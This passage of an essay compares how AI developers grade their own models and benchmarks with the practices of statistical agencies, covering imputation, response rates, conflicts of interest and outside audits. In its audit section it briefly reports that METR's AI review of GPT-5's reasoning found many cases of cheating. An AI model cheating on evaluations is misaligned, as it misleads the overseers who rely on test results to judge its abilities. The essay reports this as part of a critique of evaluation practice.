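Equal error rates wouldn't be enough if the grader's errors favour a related model, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison for each model it wants to grade. The status should also apply only to one version of the grader and one kind of task. Skill at coding is weak evidence of skill at other work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate that work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026,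 in *The Epoch Brief*).

The evidence is practical to collect for short answers. One person could grade 1,470 answers in about 120 hours at five minutes each, although establishing the truth would take longer. Long tasks require far more time and money. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. Developers are therefore least likely to have this evidence for the long tasks that newer models can do.

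### Most of the data may be generated

An agency usually knows which values are missing and imputes only a minority of its data, which limits the effect of imputation errors. In the 2020 census, the count imputation rate was 0.9 percent. If the imputed households were actually of average size but the Bureau made them 10 percent too large, the national total would be about 0.09 percent too high. If the same error affected 90 percent of households, the total would be 9 percent too high.

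An evaluation can still be accurate when only a small share of its data is observed. *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias* reports that samples with response rates as low as 10 percent may give highly accurate estimates in certain cases. A developer who chooses at random which answers people grade can work with an even smaller share, as in the earlier example, where 500 human grades corrected 10,000 model grades.

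The Census Bureau runs a few business surveys that collect nothing from small firms. The firms that respond must make up at least 70 percent of the target, which is feasible where a few large firms account for most of an industry's sales. In a score based on 1,000 equally weighted questions, no small group of questions accounts for most of the total, so a developer can't use this approach and has to rely on random selection.

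This objection is harder to answer for training. A developer can subtract a grader's average error from a test score, but it has no similar correction for a trained model. It also can't limit donors to human text if it doesn't know which web pages people wrote. One partial solution is to keep pages collected before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 as a pool of almost entirely human text, but that pool contains nothing about later events and becomes less useful every year. For newer web text the objection stands, and developers will often have to flag the text's origin as "unknown".

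### A developer grades its own product

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gains little from whether inflation is 2.6 or 2.8 percent, though politicians may care a great deal. An AI developer, by contrast, wants to sell the product it is evaluating. It chooses the questions, the grader and the pass mark, and then decides whether to publish the score.

Outside audits could reduce this conflict of interest. In a voluntary accord with the White House, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

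Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. An auditor hired to monitor safety might also never examine how the company graded its published benchmark results.

Even a capable auditor depends on what the company provides. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, and this review found many cases of cheating. So the audit relied partly on OpenAI's word and partly on model-generated labels.

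METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had a high level of access, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and, according to the report, removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

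Statistical agencies also withhold information from reviewers. The National Academies panel never learned the exact criteria agencies use to hide table cells in each business survey to protect confidentiality, because publishing them could weaken the protection. But that secrecy protects the firms that supplied the data, whereas Anthropic's redactions at least partly protect the company under review.

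Outsiders can review a benchmark without a developer's cooperation if enough material is public. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had recently examined eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

A developer would come closest to an agency's position if the auditor drew the human-labelled sample, hired the raters and had the right to publish the corrected score, whatever it was. The auditor would still have reason to please a client that might hire it again. A public body or a group of developers could pay the fees instead, but the accord leaves the hiring to each company.

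### The agencies' own record is mixed

The agencies' thresholds are largely conventions. NCES calls for a bias study when fewer than 85 percent of a sample respond, and the Office of Management and Budget sets the threshold at 80 percent, but bias does not change abruptly at either rate.

Practice has also varied within a single agency. Under the rules the National Academies panel describes, if an estimate had a standard error equal to 35 percent of its value, the Census Bureau's manufacturing survey would have published it unmarked, while its survey of service industries would have suppressed it. The capital expenditures survey had no procedure for marking unreliable estimates. The panel saw no compelling reason for such differences. It also criticised the surveys for calculating standard errors as if imputed values were real, a mistake that both agencies and AI developers make.

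Critics within survey research have a more basic complaint, that the response rate is a poor guide to bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies by Groves and Peytcheva that found very little correlation between the two. In another comparison, a five-day survey with 25 percent response and a longer one with 50 percent gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items. But a Belgian health survey with a higher response rate, 61 percent, put the rate of poor health 19 percent lower than the census did.

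In surveys about volunteering, giving some demographic groups more weight doesn't remove the bias, because people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys than others in the same group. The Council warns that trying to raise the response rate may lead interviewers to pursue the people most likely to agree to take part, which won't necessarily reduce bias.

The best defence of response rates is Brick and Tourangeau's reanalysis of Groves and Peytcheva's data, summarised in the survey methodology blog post *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017). The original analysis compared 959 separate estimates. Estimates from the same survey can share a response rate, and a shared rate can't explain why some of them are more biased than others. Brick and Tourangeau combined the estimates into one bias score per survey and found a stronger correlation between bias and response rate, though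 its size depended somewhat on how they combined the estimates. They concluded that response rates may not predict bias very well but are "far from irrelevant".

Federal statisticians take a similar view. *A Systematic Review of Nonresponse Bias Studies in Federally Sponsored Surveys* (Miller, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2020) calls the response rate a valuable measure of quality but accepts that a low rate doesn't always mean more bias. The National Research Council adds that interviewers who hear that response rates don't matter may conclude that their efforts to interview people who are hard to reach don't matter either.

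On this view, a low response rate is mainly a reason to investigate, so the quality of the investigations matters a great deal. Miller and colleagues reviewed 165 of them and found that 30 didn't report the survey's response rate. Most reported that weighting had reduced the bias in at least one variable, but most of these claims were undocumented. This is a problem for the Census Bureau, which lifts its thresholds based on such studies.

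A developer that relies on users to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down has the same problem as the surveys about volunteering. Paying people to grade a random 5 percent of conversations could give better evidence than ratings from the half of users who chose to give them. But a developer that says it has validated its grader without reporting the sample size and error rates repeats the fault that Miller and colleagues found in the agencies' studies.
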